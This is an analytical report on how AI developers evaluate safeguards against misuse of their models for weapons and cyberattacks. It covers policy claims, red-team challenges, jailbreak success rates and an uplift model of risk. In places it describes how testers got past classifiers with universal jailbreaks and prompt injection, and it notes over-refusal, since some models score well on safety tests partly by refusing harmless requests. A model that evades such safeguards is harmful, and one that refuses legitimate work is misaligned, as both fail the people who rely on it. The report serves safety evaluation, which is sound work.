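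Either result can be misleading on its own. If a model refuses dangerous requests and lacks dangerous knowledge, even publishing its weights should carry little risk. If it refuses but has the knowledge, the company may be able to offer it as a controlled service, but must protect the weights and be careful about letting customers retrain it. A model that complies but has little dangerous knowledge may be safe for now, though the company shouldn't rely on the same safeguards for a more capable successor. A model that complies and has the knowledge needs stronger safeguards before any kind of release.

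A small demonstration in *Mind the Mitigation Gap* (Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues, 2025) shows why the comparison matters. The researchers had no access to models without safeguards, so they measured knowledge with chemistry questions mild enough not to trigger refusals, then rewrote those questions as realistic dangerous requests. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 both answered 70–75% of the chemistry questions correctly, but GPT-4o complied with half of the dangerous requests and o1 with under 15%, a difference that a knowledge test alone would have missed. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro also complied with under 15% but answered only 55% and 45% of the chemistry questions correctly, so a refusal test alone would not have distinguished them from o1. The demonstration used models from 2024 and was not a formal risk assessment.

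In early 2025, companies rarely published test results both with and without safeguards. Bowen and colleagues found that OpenAI had published both for o1. Anthropic had reported results for a "low-refusal" version of its models without defining the term, and Google had tested Gemini 1.5 only with its safeguards in place. Meta publicly described its tests on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons in one sentence, stating that it had detected no "meaningful uplift". In a separate cybersecurity study, Meta described tests "without guardrails" in which its models still refused some requests, so those results understated what the models could do.

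OpenAI's August 2026 comparison of the public GPT-5.6 Sol with the version for vetted defenders is closer to what Bowen and colleagues want. It gives a good idea of how much the restrictions hold back, but OpenAI trained the defenders' version separately, so safeguards don't account for all of the difference.

### Relying on safeguards without a full case

Stein-Perlman (2025), in *AI companies have started saying safeguards are load-bearing*, points out that by August 2025 Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI had all begun to say that their strongest models might have dangerous biological capabilities. To justify releasing these models, they now had to show that their safeguards stopped misuse through their own services and that their security stopped extremists from getting the weights.

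Stein-Perlman thought none of them had done so completely. He thought Anthropic and OpenAI had published a reasonable plan for preventing misuse through their services, with decent evidence to support it, but not a full safety case. Google DeepMind didn't mention in its report that it used classifiers to block harmful answers, or how robust they were. xAI reported that its model complied with almost no harmful requests even without filters, but Stein-Perlman noted that the model answered direct questions about making the nerve agent sarin. He acknowledged that xAI might have intended this and aimed its filters at a narrower set of dangers.

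Stein-Perlman was more critical of the companies' claims about security. OpenAI stated that it had "sufficiently minimized" the risks but did not name the attackers it could stop. Anthropic claimed protection against most attackers, including organized criminals. But its standard excluded insiders who had, or could request, access to systems that process the weights, and a hacker may be able to take over an insider's account. Anthropic (2026) confirms in its log of policy changes that it widened this exclusion on May 14, 2025, the month it activated ASL-3, and calls the revision minor. Stein-Perlman presumed that Anthropic could not have met the older standard, and the timing is consistent with that but does not prove it.

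He was working from what the companies had published, and some of his judgments are guesses, as he acknowledges about OpenAI's security. He also considered misuse through companies' own services a smaller problem than stolen weights or models with goals of their own. The central criticism doesn't depend on those views. Once a company says its model may be dangerous, readers need evidence about the whole system of protection, including its security, not just good results from one classifier.

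### What changed in 2026

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) committed the company not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm unless its measures kept risks "below acceptable levels". According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an outside analysis, the original policy included a promise to pause if the company couldn't put adequate protections in place in time. Anthropic changed its commitments in February 2026 with Version 3, which separates what the company plans to do regardless of its competitors from what it recommends for the whole industry. Anthropic does not unconditionally promise to follow those recommendations.

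Anthropic (2026) gives several reasons for the new policy. Its models now pass most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it can't argue convincingly that the risk is low, but the tests don't show that the risk is high either. It supported a longer laboratory trial, but the results were ambiguous, and more powerful models are out before such studies finish. Some of the strongest protections might also be impossible for one company to achieve. Anthropic considered defining its higher safety levels so that it could meet them easily, but decided that this would defeat their purpose.

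Anthropic also argues, in its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in effect since July, that if careful developers paused while others continued, those with the weakest protections would set the pace. It concedes that this situation has not yet arisen. Stelling and colleagues credit Anthropic with explaining the change in public, which would help outsiders tell a considered revision from a simple weakening. Still, outsiders could have held Anthropic to a promise to pause under stated conditions. The newer commitment to publish and grade its own goals is weaker, although the company remains free to pause.

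Under the new policy, Anthropic plans to keep its ASL-3 protections for models that could help a novice with known biological or chemical weapons. These protections include classifiers "at least as robust as our initial Constitutional Classifiers". Someone with access to both systems could test that claim, but they would first have to know which early version Anthropic meant, since the prototype that faced human attackers was quite different from the lighter version that followed. For the industry, the policy recommends a "strong argument" that individuals and small teams will not become "significantly more likely" to cause a catastrophe, without setting a number for "significantly".

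Anthropic now also publishes Risk Reports every three to six months, covering capabilities, threat models and protections together. In them, the company explains whether it believes a model's benefits justify its risks. Readers therefore have to check the claimed benefits as well as the risks, because a company that expects larger benefits could accept a larger risk. The policy requires outside review of these reports only in certain circumstances, and in February Anthropic said that its models did not yet require one. Anthropic says that in April it gave the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an oversight body outside its board of directors, the power to request reviews and to approve the company's choice of reviewers.

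OpenAI's standards are also changing. Much of the policy it was rewriting in August dates from 2023, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), published in November, says the company now uses safety cases and requires a safety review before a model moves from research to employee use and again before public release. At each stage, the company asks whether the combined protections are "sufficient" for the model's capabilities and access. Readers would need to see the safety cases to learn what "sufficient" means. OpenAI's internal advisory group "may" review these decisions.

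Google and xAI made their policies less specific during 2025. Stelling and colleagues found that Google DeepMind had replaced a list of evidence it would monitor after release with a general phrase. It had also promised that red teaming would lead to updated safety cases, but changed this to say that they "may" be updated. In February 2025 xAI committed to having outsiders test its safeguards, but by August it said only that it might share documents with them. Meta's threshold applied only if a model would "uniquely enable" a threat scenario, so a dangerous model could stay below it if a rival's model was equally capable. The weaknesses in Google's policy have mattered more since October 2026, when the company could not rule out that Gemini 4 Argon had reached some of its thresholds.

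The next table compares four of these claims. xAI's security claim comes from Stein-Perlman.

| Claim | Attacker | Harm | Required protection | Tolerated risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, "High" capability, 2025 | Novices, in its biology tests | Thousands dead or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage | Safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk | No probability |
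| xAI, 2025 | A "motivated non-state actor" trying to steal the model | More than 100 deaths or $1 billion in damage, from misuse | Security "sufficient" to prevent theft | No probability |
| Anthropic, ASL-3, 2025 | People with basic scientific training | Harm from chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons | "Significant obstacles" on the likeliest paths | No probability |
| Anthropic, novel weapons, 2026 | A team with, for example, millions of dollars and recent PhDs | Consequences at least comparable to COVID-19 | ASL-3 protections applied to more uses | For the industry, no "significantly" higher chance of harm |

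Anthropic's newest entry describes the attacker and the harm much more precisely than its 2025 report did. The last two columns have improved less.

### A checklist for reading a self-report

1. Copy out the sentence in which the company claims that the risk is acceptable, and mark the attacker, the harm, the level of protection and the tolerated risk. If one is missing, the company can supply it later in whatever way suits the result.

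2. Separate promises from options. "May", "as appropriate" and "potential safeguards" commit a company to very little.

3. Find the baseline, because the added danger will seem smaller next to a rival's latest model than next to the tools of 2023.

4. Check that the company tested the system it deployed, including the same classifiers and thresholds. Then look for users outside that system, such as contractors, vetted customers and people who reach the model through another company.

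5. Look for results with the safeguards off and on, from the same questions. If the company gives only a refusal rate, look for how it chose the requests and how hard its testers tried to disguise them.

6. Find out who checked the claim, who chose them, what they could see and whether they could publish without the company's permission. Even a regular audit may cover very little. Anthropic's 2025 policy provided for an outside review about once a year, but only of whether the company had followed its procedures.

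7. List what the company withheld and note which steps of the argument depend on it. Secrecy about a weapon is reasonable, but it leaves those steps unverified unless someone independent has seen the material.

8. Look for evidence that would change the company's mind, and for a deadline. In its ASL-3 report, Anthropic listed developments that could weaken its argument, such as a black market in jailbreaks, and promised to investigate and take corrective action within 30 days of learning of a meaningful change. It did not commit to any particular remedy.

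9. Compare the document with its previous version. A change made shortly before a major release deserves particular attention, especially if the company gives no reason for it.

10. Read the admitted failures. In October 2024, Anthropic disclosed that it had completed one set of evaluations three days late and that some of its tests had lacked basic techniques for drawing out a model's full ability. The second failure was more serious, because tests like that can make a dangerous model look safe.

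## Testing safeguards against attackers

Tests that are too easy can also make a safeguard look stronger than it is. Developers try to avoid this through *red teaming*, in which people or programs deliberately attack the protections. The results depend on who attacked, how long they spent, what help they had and what counted as success.

### How a red-team test works

A test starts with a set of harmful requests. They should resemble a real attacker's, because safeguards that hold on one request may fail on another, as Anthropic acknowledges. The best requests are sensitive, since they reveal where someone making a weapon would need help. OpenAI keeps its biological attack scenarios from the public for that reason but showed them to selected outsiders, according to its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026).

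The developer then has to define a harmful answer. Counting every reply that isn't a refusal would exaggerate the danger, because a jailbroken model often gives vague or incomplete answers. Anthropic asks a *helpful-only* model, one without safeguards, each question and lists the details that keep appearing in its replies. A language model then counts how many of those details a tester's answer contains. In later tests of Anthropic's classifiers, Cunningham and colleagues called an answer harmful if it scored at least half as high as the helpful-only model's. That threshold is a convention, since half the details might be useless to an attacker or might be the ones the attacker lacked. Cybersecurity allows a more direct check, and OpenAI tests whether a jailbroken model can still write working attack code for known flaws in a browser component.

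Testers should have at least the skill and time of the attackers in the threat model. Even a safeguard meant to stop novices needs expert testers, because a novice can use a jailbreak that an expert has published. Companies often give testers help that a real attacker wouldn't have. OpenAI told outside firms which layer of its system had blocked them, and its own red team could read the model's written reasoning and the safeguard policies. This help lets a short test approximate a longer attack, though nobody knows how much longer.

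During the test, the developer records how much effort attacks take as well as whether they succeed. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, treats red teaming in *Making safeguard evaluations actionable* as a way to estimate how much work a malicious person must do to evade the safeguards. Since testing every safeguard at once is often impractical, AISI suggests testing them separately and combining the results. The combined estimate must account for the shared failures described earlier, or it will overstate how well the safeguards work.

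Finally, the developer fixes the weaknesses the testers found and tests again. Rerunning the old attacks shows whether the fixes stop them, but the testers also have to try new attacks on the repaired system, because a slightly different attack might still work.

### The large test behind ASL-3

Anthropic's main evidence for its ASL-3 protections came from a public challenge. Participants tried to get a guarded model to answer eight questions about chemical weapons, and they received a grader's score for each answer.

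On the first question, 339 people got past the classifiers, but only four of them answered all eight questions. Those four each needed an estimated 33 hours or more, and 50 on average. Testers who already had seven answers needed at least three more hours for the last one, and the sixth question took at least 40 rounds of feedback from the grader. An attacker outside the test would have no grader and might not know whether an answer was right.

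Four in 339 is about 1.2%, but this rate doesn't measure a determined attacker's chance of success. Some of the 339 may have given up early, and the count excludes everyone who failed on the first question.

The successful jailbreaks also usually produced less detail than the helpful-only model. On seven of the eight questions, the jailbroken answers scored between 59% and 75% of that model's average. On the remaining question they scored slightly higher, 4.8 points against 4.4, although Anthropic describes the helpful-only scores as "consistently much higher". Testers also moved on as soon as an answer passed, so part of the shortfall is due to stopping early rather than to the limits of the jailbreaks.

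Anthropic also cites the earlier study by Sharma and colleagues, in which the company invited 405 people to attack a prototype. In an estimated 3,000 hours or more, participants found no universal jailbreak that produced answers nearly as detailed as an unguarded model's on most questions.

Anthropic acknowledges that the classifiers it deployed were smaller than the ones these attackers faced and may have been weaker. It had also tuned the deployed ones to block fewer harmless requests. It adds that few models had classifiers at the time, and that attackers would probably get better at defeating classifiers with practice.

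### Connecting the old results to the new classifiers

To fill this gap, Anthropic ran automated tests on the classifiers it was about to release.

| Test material | Share blocked |
|---|---|
| WMDP, a public set of questions related to weapons of mass destruction | 64.6% |
| Virology Capabilities Test, a set of difficult laboratory questions | 72.3% |
| Material from Anthropic's own trial of planning a biological attack | 100% |
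| 25 harmful biology questions in about 10,000 disguised versions | 99.7% |
| Successful attacks from a bug bounty on an early system | 98.3%, against 93.1% for the classifiers that people had attacked |

The two lowest figures are less worrying than they look. Those question sets exclude clearly hazardous material, so a filter that blocked every question would block legitimate science.

The 99.7% figure is less precise than it looks because the 10,000 test examples are versions of only 25 questions, disguised in ways Anthropic already knew about. Testing more versions of those questions won't reveal whether the classifier fails on a different one.

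The release version blocked 98.3% of the attacks, compared with 93.1% for the classifiers that had withstood thousands of hours of human attack. This comparison matters most to Anthropic's argument. The share of attacks that got through fell from 6.9% to 1.7%, which is reasonable evidence that the release version was at least as good against those attacks. But it could still be worse at recognizing new ones, and no automated test of known attacks can rule that out.

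Anthropic tested its rapid repairs in a similar way. It took about 16,000 prompts from the study by Sharma and colleagues and split them by date. After it trained a classifier on many variations of the earlier attacks, the success rate of the later ones fell from 11% to 0.53%. Splitting by date is sensible because developers also learn from early attacks and then face later ones. However, the people who wrote the later prompts were attacking the old classifier and never got to respond to the new one, so the drop probably overstates what retraining achieves against people who keep trying.

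Anthropic ran a small trial to test whether a working jailbreak helped people plan how to obtain an infectious virus. The 24 participants had scientific training but no biology experience, and they had up to 16 hours to plan. Eight had only internet search, eight had an unguarded model, and eight had a guarded model plus a tool that applied an expert's jailbreak for them. Biosecurity specialists graded the plans. The group with the unguarded model did significantly better than the other two. The jailbreak group did about as well as the internet search group, even though it was given an extra day because of technical problems.

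With only eight people per group, the comparison could have missed a small benefit from the jailbreak. Anthropic also cautions that other jailbreaks may do less damage to a model's abilities. Cunningham and colleagues later found that this damage varied widely between jailbreaks. Claude Opus 4 correctly answered 74.2% of a set of hard multiple-choice science questions in normal use, 49% under one jailbreak and 32.3% under another.

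### What a refusal rate measures

The refusal rates given earlier for OpenAI's cyber jailbreak tests, 91.5% for Astra and 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol, depend heavily on where the prompts came from. OpenAI had attacker models, which are programs that search for jailbreaks, write prompts to defeat its past models. It then gave the same prompts to each model it tested, without the classifiers that surround the model in the product. Half the prompts came from an attacker model that had contributed nothing to Astra's training data. A separate score for that half would be more informative than the average.

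The comparison favors Astra because the prompts were written to defeat older models. On the equivalent test for high-risk biology, Sol refused 5.8% of the prompts and Astra refused 97.3%. OpenAI cautions that the older models' scores don't represent their performance on real traffic, so Sol's score doesn't show that it lets through 94% of biological misuse.

OpenAI gives a 95% confidence interval of 88.4% to 94.4% for Astra's cyber score. The interval accounts for the limited number of test prompts, but not for the larger uncertainty about whether those prompts resemble the ones attackers will write.

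The 91.5% is how often one model, by itself, refused one list of prompts, and the full product may do better. It doesn't measure how much harm the other 8.5% of answers could do, or how long a person would need to find a prompt that works. A model can also raise its score by refusing too much. GPT-6 Luna, the cheapest model in OpenAI's GPT-6 family, scored 87.5% on the same test, ahead of the more capable GPT-6 Sol at 79.8%. OpenAI notes that some of Luna's higher scores may reflect a broader tendency to refuse.

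Testing harmless requests alongside harmful ones helps to show whether a safeguard also blocks legitimate users. The nonprofit SecureBio tested both kinds on the safeguarded version of Astra, which refused 82.9% of the biology requests that SecureBio thought it should refuse, up from 66.2% for Sol. It also wrongly refused 4.7% of harmless requests, up from 1% for Sol.

### The average attempt and the worst one

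An average success rate gives the chance that a single prompt works, but attackers send many prompts and need only one approach that works. If, for illustration, each attempt independently had an 8.5% chance of success, an attacker would have a 59% chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts and a 90% chance in 26.

OpenAI also runs a test that comes closer to this situation. An automated attacker holds a conversation with the model, adapts to its replies and gets a fixed number of tries. The model passes only if it gives no unsafe help in any of them. Allowing more tries can only lower the score, so interpreting it requires knowing how many the attacker had.

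The testing company Gray Swan made repeated attempts at *prompt injection*, in which an attacker hides text in a web page or file to hijack an agent. The estimated success rate within 15 attempts was 8.5% against Astra (the same as the figure above by coincidence) and 27.0% against Sol.

The worst case matters even more for universal jailbreaks because people can share them. If 1.2% of testers can find one, as in Anthropic's challenge, there is about a 70% chance that at least one of a hundred similar people working separately will. Once that person publishes the jailbreak, those who failed to find one can use it too.

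### What it means when nobody succeeds

Companies often report that testers found nothing. The strength of that result depends on how many chances the testers had. If every attempt has the same probability *p* of success, and the attempts are independent, the chance that all *n* of them fail is:

P(no successes) = (1 − p)ⁿ

If the true success rate is 1%, the chance that 300 attempts all fail is about 5%. A higher success rate would have produced at least one success more than 95% of the time, so statisticians call 1% the *95% upper bound*. Dividing three by the number of failed attempts gives a quick estimate of this bound when no attempt succeeds. Lowering it to 0.1% takes about 3,000 failures.

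Even if all 300 of the testers' attempts fail, the true success rate could still be 1%. At that rate, an attacker who also makes 300 attempts has a 95% chance of succeeding at least once. A clean result therefore can't rule out success by an attacker who makes as many attempts as the testers did.

Real attempts aren't independent, which usually makes the true bound weaker. If ten testers make 30 attempts each, and each tester keeps varying a single idea, the 300 failures amount to little more than ten failed ideas. The upper bound for ten independent failures is about 26%.

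Attackers also learn as they go, so the 301st attempt may be far more likely to work than the first. In Anthropic's challenge, all four successful testers needed at least 33 hours. If Anthropic had stopped everyone after 30 hours, it would have recorded thousands of failed attempts and no complete success. The formula would then have given a tiny upper bound on the chance of success, which a few more hours of testing would have proved wrong.

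In later tests, Cunningham and colleagues offered rewards of up to $35,000 for jailbreaks. They counted a jailbreak as high-risk if it answered at least six of eight weapons questions in half the detail an unguarded model would give, and as universal only if it answered all eight.

| Anthropic system | Attempts | High-risk jailbreaks | Per million attempts | Universal jailbreaks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
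| Previous generation | 695,000 | 13 | 18.7 | 4 |
| Exchange classifier | 226,000 | 2 | 8.8 | 1 |
| First cascade | 569,000 | 5 | 8.8 | None in the reward program |
| Final system with probe | 198,000 | 1 | 5.1 | None |

The trend is encouraging, but the exact ratios deserve little weight. The final system's rate, about a quarter of the previous generation's, is based on a single success. If the two systems were equally easy to beat and the attempts were independent, chance would produce a result at least this favorable to the final system about 15% of the time. Cunningham and colleagues also replaced half the questions and changed the rewards before testing the last two systems, so they didn't give all four the same test.

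Nobody in the reward program found a universal jailbreak for the first cascade, but experts working outside the program did, with substantial effort and automated tools. A reward program can therefore miss a universal jailbreak and make a system look stronger than it is.

Nobody found a universal jailbreak for the final system in an estimated 1,736 hours. If discoveries came at a steady rate, that result would still be consistent with one every 580 hours, which is about the total for twelve people working 50 hours each. The rate is unlikely to be steady, so how the hours were divided among people also matters. If a hundred people worked about 17 hours each, the test would reveal little about what one person could do in 50 hours.

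Four private red-teaming firms tested OpenAI's Astra and found no jailbreak that met the company's criteria for severity. OpenAI doesn't report how many hours the firms spent or how many attempts they made, so outsiders can't use the result to set even a rough bound on how hard such a jailbreak is to find. OpenAI's own searches did find new jailbreaks that got the model to help develop attack code, and the company then added protections against them. Part of its automated testing used an estimated 200,000 hours of computing on specialized chips.

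### What government testers found

The longest record of outside testing comes from AISI, which has found universal jailbreaks in every system it has tested. Finding them has become harder, however. For biological misuse, AISI reports that the expert time needed rose 40-fold between two models released six months apart. Xander Davies, who leads the institute's red team, said in his talk *State of Jailbreaks* that it rose from about 10 minutes to 7 hours.

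The improvement is uneven. Davies said that on one model, his team needed about five hours to break the safeguards against biological misuse but only about ten minutes to break those against other kinds of harm. A developer can therefore truthfully say that its biological safeguards are hard to break even when its other safeguards are easy to break. Models whose weights anyone can download were about 15 times easier to break than closed systems.

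More capable models aren't automatically harder to jailbreak. In AISI's data, capability accounts for only about a tenth of the variation in resistance. According to Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK’s AISI finds*, the institute says the differences usually depend on "how much company effort and resource" has gone into the defenses. A good result for one company's model therefore may not carry over to a rival's model or to the same company's next product.

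AISI was still bypassing model safeguards in 2026. In May, The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) reported that the institute's red team had taken about six hours to get hacking tips from OpenAI's newest ChatGPT chatbot. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reported that the institute also found a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5. It worked on every malicious cyber request OpenAI had supplied, including in longer tasks where the model acted as an agent.

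These hours aren't directly comparable with those in Anthropic's challenge because the testers, questions and access all differed. But both sets of results suggest that the best safeguards of 2025 and early 2026 take a skilled attacker between several hours and a few weeks of full-time work to get past. That is a real obstacle for someone who would otherwise need minutes, but a small one for an organized group with months to work on it.

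Government testers also help developers find weaknesses they have missed. AISI began testing ChatGPT agent's and GPT-5's safeguards against biological misuse in May 2025. OpenAI describes this work as a continuing collaboration not tied to any one launch. The law firm Burges Salmon writes in a summary that AISI had access to versions of the models without safeguards, and that tests by AISI and its American counterpart, CAISI, led Anthropic to change the design of its classifiers.

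CAISI found two previously unknown flaws in ChatGPT agent that could, under certain conditions, let an attacker take control of a user's session. Its demonstration of the attack worked about half the time. OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day. The flaws were in the software around the model, so testers would not have found them by only asking the model dangerous questions.

### Who picks the attacks, and how long the result lasts

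A developer that hires its own testers influences the result, even if everyone is honest, because it chooses the testers' skills, the questions, the hours and the definition of success. The four firms OpenAI used had worked with it before, so they had useful experience of its systems but also a reason to want the next contract. In a case study published in November 2026, AISI showed that the choice of attack strategy alone can make a test of monitoring software misleading. Having someone other than the developer choose the attacks would remove part of this problem. When testers use questions supplied by the company, as AISI did with GPT-5.5, breaking the safeguards is convincing evidence of a weakness, but failing to break them would show only that they hold on those questions.

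Anthropic pays up to $26,000 for a universal jailbreak, which is $520 an hour for someone who needs 50 hours. This should attract people who want money and are willing to tell Anthropic what they found, but it won't attract someone who wants to use the jailbreak or can sell it for more. Anthropic acknowledges that a higher price elsewhere could undermine its program.

Even good test results become outdated. In February 2026, AISI announced an automated technique that generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. If a program can find these jailbreaks, the number of hours a human expert once needed is a much weaker measure of a system's safety. Old jailbreaks also become less useful as tests because developers train new models to resist them. OpenAI reruns past jailbreaks before each release, which is a good way to catch safeguards that have got worse, but a perfect score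 only shows that the model still resists those particular attacks.

The developer's own changes can also make a result obsolete. After Anthropic rewrote its biology classifier in August 2026, its earlier test results no longer applied to the system in use. Smaller changes can matter as much, because software faults can let attacks past a working classifier. Cunningham and colleagues recommend testing the complete system as users will meet it. A red-team report should therefore give the date and the exact version tested, and the developer has to test again after any significant change.

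## From test results to an estimate of risk

A result such as "50 hours to defeat" describes the safeguards, but someone deciding whether to allow a release needs to know how many fewer harmful attacks would succeed because of those 50 hours. Companies rarely publish an estimate of that number.

In *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse*, Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues (2025) show how a developer could estimate risk from test results. They write a complete safety case for an invented developer. Its main claim is that the developer's AI assistant, with safeguards, adds no more than a stated amount of expected harm, which the developer could measure in deaths or money lost per year.

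Three smaller claims support the main one. The first is that the assistant can add that much harm only by helping novices along one identified route, such as making a particular kind of weapon. A novice here is someone with little relevant experience and less than $30,000 to spend. The second is that the safeguards and the developer's procedures keep the risk on that route below the limit. The third is that the safeguards will stay in place for as long as the assistant is available.

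### Measuring an attacker's effort

The evaluation starts like the red-team tests described earlier, with people trying to get a set of harmful requests answered. The developer then plots how many answers each person has obtained against the hours they have spent evading the safeguards.

These curves hold more information than a single number. One tester may get nothing for 50 hours, then find a universal jailbreak and get every answer at once. Another may get a new answer every few hours, each requiring fresh effort. Both might finish after 60 hours, but only the first has a jailbreak that would let other people skip the work.

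The developer hires testers for their skill at evading safeguards, pays them for success and gives them no shares in the company. They can take the requests in any order and buy jailbreaks on black markets, as a real attacker could.

Account bans need a separate test, because testers who keep losing their accounts would spend little time looking for jailbreaks. In the main test, the developer leaves the accounts open but tells testers when it would have banned them. A second team measures how long it takes to get a new account past the identity checks, and the developer adds that time to a tester's score for each account the tester would have lost. For example, if a tester works for 40 hours and would have lost six accounts, and replacing each one takes five hours, the developer records 70 hours.

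Repairs raise a similar problem, because a tester who finds a jailbreak could make every request on the list before the next daily update, whereas a real attacker might have only a few useful questions that day. In the example, the developer therefore repairs the system during the test after every three answers or 24 hours, whichever comes first. It then combines all the curves into one estimate of how long it takes to get any given number of answers.

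### From effort to expected harm

The next step is the *uplift model*, which turns hours into harm. Its basic formula gives the expected harm per year, R, when people have access to an assistant A:

R(A) = a × D × ∫ p(t, A) f(t) dt

Here *a* is the number of attempts per year and *D* the average damage from a success. The function *p(t, A)* is the chance that someone who spends time *t* on an attempt succeeds, and *f(t)* describes how long people persist before they give up. The integral averages the chance of success over the more and the less persistent. The assistant's uplift, U, is the difference between two such estimates:

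U = R(guarded assistant) − R(no assistant)

The red-team results determine the success curve for the guarded assistant. Suppose a novice with an unguarded assistant gets Q requests answered per day, so that *r* requests take r/Q days. The safeguards add E(r) days of evasion:

p(r/Q + E(r), guarded) = p(r/Q, unguarded)

This means the person reaches the same chance of success as before, but later. In this model, safeguards never make an attack impossible. They reduce harm because some people give up before they have spent the extra time.

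### An example with invented numbers

The numbers in this example are all illustrative. Ten people a year make a serious attempt, and each success kills 1,000 people. Half of them give up after 20 working days, 30% after 60 and 20% after 120, for an average of 52 days. Each working day adds 1 in 100,000 to a person's chance of success with ordinary tools, or 1 in 10,000 with an unguarded model. They work ten hours a day, so a 50-hour search for a jailbreak takes five days, and they make no other progress while searching.

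| Situation | Average days of useful work | Expected deaths per year | Deaths added by the model | Added risk removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI model | 52, with ordinary tools | 5.2 | None | |
| Unguarded model | 52 | 52 | 46.8 | None |
| One 50-hour search, after which the jailbreak keeps working | 47 | 47 | 41.8 | 11% |
| A new 50-hour search after every five days of use | 26 | 26 | 20.8 | 56% |
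| The same, plus 100 hours each time to replace banned accounts | 13 | 13 | 7.8 | 83% |

A safeguard that takes 50 hours to defeat removes only 11% of the added risk here if attackers have to defeat it only once, because even the least persistent are willing to spend 200 hours. It removes much more when repairs and bans force attackers to start again. Developers therefore need to report how long a jailbreak keeps working as well as how long it takes to find.

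Doubling the single search to 100 hours reduces the added deaths only from 41.8 to 36.8. Three other inputs, which red teaming can't measure, affect the estimate far more. If a hundred people tried each year instead of ten, the 41.8 would become 418, and a tenfold increase in the deaths per success would have the same effect. If the model without safeguards only doubled a person's daily chance of success, it would add 5.2 deaths a year rather than 46.8.

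The percentages in the last column are more reliable in that they don't depend on the number of attempts or the deaths per success, which multiply every row and so cancel out. A developer that can't estimate either number could still estimate what fraction of the added risk its safeguards remove, but not whether the remaining risk is tolerable.

The straight-line success curve is also a simplification. If nobody could succeed with less than 60 days of help from the model, a five-day delay would stop everyone who gives up after 60 days, so the same 50 hours would reduce risk by more.

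Clymer and colleagues call their model a toy model with highly uncertain inputs. They list six assumptions and concede that some are false, but argue that a developer can choose cautious values to compensate. For example, the model assumes a fixed number of attempts per year, but a capable assistant could make the project look feasible to people who would never have started. A developer could allow for them by raising *a*, but would have to guess by how much. The model also assumes that the assistant affects risk only by saving time, though it might also make a successful attack deadlier. In the finished safety case, "expert assessment" is the only evidence for several claims, including that the inputs are cautious. The formulas let other people see and dispute those judgments, but add no evidence for them.

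### Keeping the estimate current

An estimate made before release can become wrong within a day if someone publishes a universal jailbreak. The imaginary developer therefore follows three rules. It releases the assistant only if the estimated risk is below the limit. It keeps red teamers working after release, giving them months to search and letting them use whatever attackers are sharing. If their results suggest that the risk will pass the limit, it strengthens the safeguards or restricts access within a month.

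To check whether a month is fast enough, Clymer and colleagues simulate a deployment in which every safeguard suddenly fails. Risk rises gradually because novices still have to carry out their projects. It takes three months to pass the limit, though that figure depends on the inputs the researchers chose. A month would be far too slow for attacks that someone could carry out within days of getting help, which may include some cyberattacks. Clymer and colleagues leave such threats as an open question.

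The month also begins only when the developer notices the problem. The failure of Anthropic's bioweapon classifiers lasted eleven months, compared with three in the simulation. It affected contractors and not the general public, but it shows that the claim that safeguards will stay in place needs separate evidence. Clymer and colleagues support that claim mainly with the developer's own commitments.

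### Jailbreaks on one day in five to ten

Anthropic did not publish an uplift model with its ASL-3 report, but such a model could use the report's forecast that effective public jailbreaks would be available on at most one day in every five to ten. Anthropic based this forecast on red teaming and on confidence that it could fix jailbreaks quickly, not on a count of days when such jailbreaks had existed.

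Suppose someone works on a weapon for 60 days. At the forecast's upper range, a jailbreak would be available on 6 to 12 of those days. If each day independently had a one-in-ten chance of a working jailbreak, the person would have a 99.8% chance of getting access on at least one day. Real jailbreaks probably last for several days at a time, so some people would get no access and others would get a long stretch. Anthropic expects an attacker to need dozens of answers, but asking 50 questions over six days takes only about eight a day.

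So the forecast doesn't establish low risk by itself. The risk also depends on whether attackers can save up their questions. If the model helps only on the day a problem comes up in the laboratory, having no jailbreak on 80% to 90% of days removes about that share of the help. But if a person can ask everything in one sitting and work from the answers, the safeguards do little more than delay them.

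Anthropic's answer relies first on its threat model, which assumes that an attacker couldn't get enough help from the model in one sitting. If that assumption is wrong, Anthropic still expects a significant reduction in risk, but with less assurance. It also expects public jailbreaks to be scarce because the classifiers cover few subjects and legitimate users can apply for an exemption, which leaves few people with a reason to look for jailbreaks. If jailbreaks proved far more common than forecast, Anthropic would "consider costly remediations", but it doesn't say how common they would have to be.

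It also argues that jailbreaks make a model less useful. The evidence includes the small planning trial described earlier, in which people with a jailbroken model did about as well as people with internet search. If that result held generally, even 12 days of access would add little.

But the trial also gives a reason to doubt the threat model. The group with an unguarded model did best after only two days, so a short period of good access helped, at least with planning. The trial didn't test whether it would help someone carry out the plan. An attacker who found a jailbreak that weakened the model less might gain a good deal from a few days of access.

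### How much help is there to remove?

Safeguards can remove only the uplift that a model would provide without them. The best evidence on that uplift comes from trials that compare people who have a model with people who have only the internet.

In the largest laboratory trial (*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, 2026), Hong, Kleinman and colleagues gave 153 people with little or no laboratory experience access to an equipped laboratory for eight weeks. Nobody taught them the methods. Together, the tasks modeled building a virus from a known genetic sequence, though participants made a virus commonly used as a research tool. Half could use the leading models of mid-2025, without safety classifiers, as well as the internet.

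Four of the 77 people who could use AI models (5.2%) completed the core sequence of three tasks, as did five of the 76 who had only the internet (6.6%). The researchers had expected 40% of the group with models to finish. Because so few people in either group did, the trial could easily have missed a real effect. The researchers calculated that it had about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

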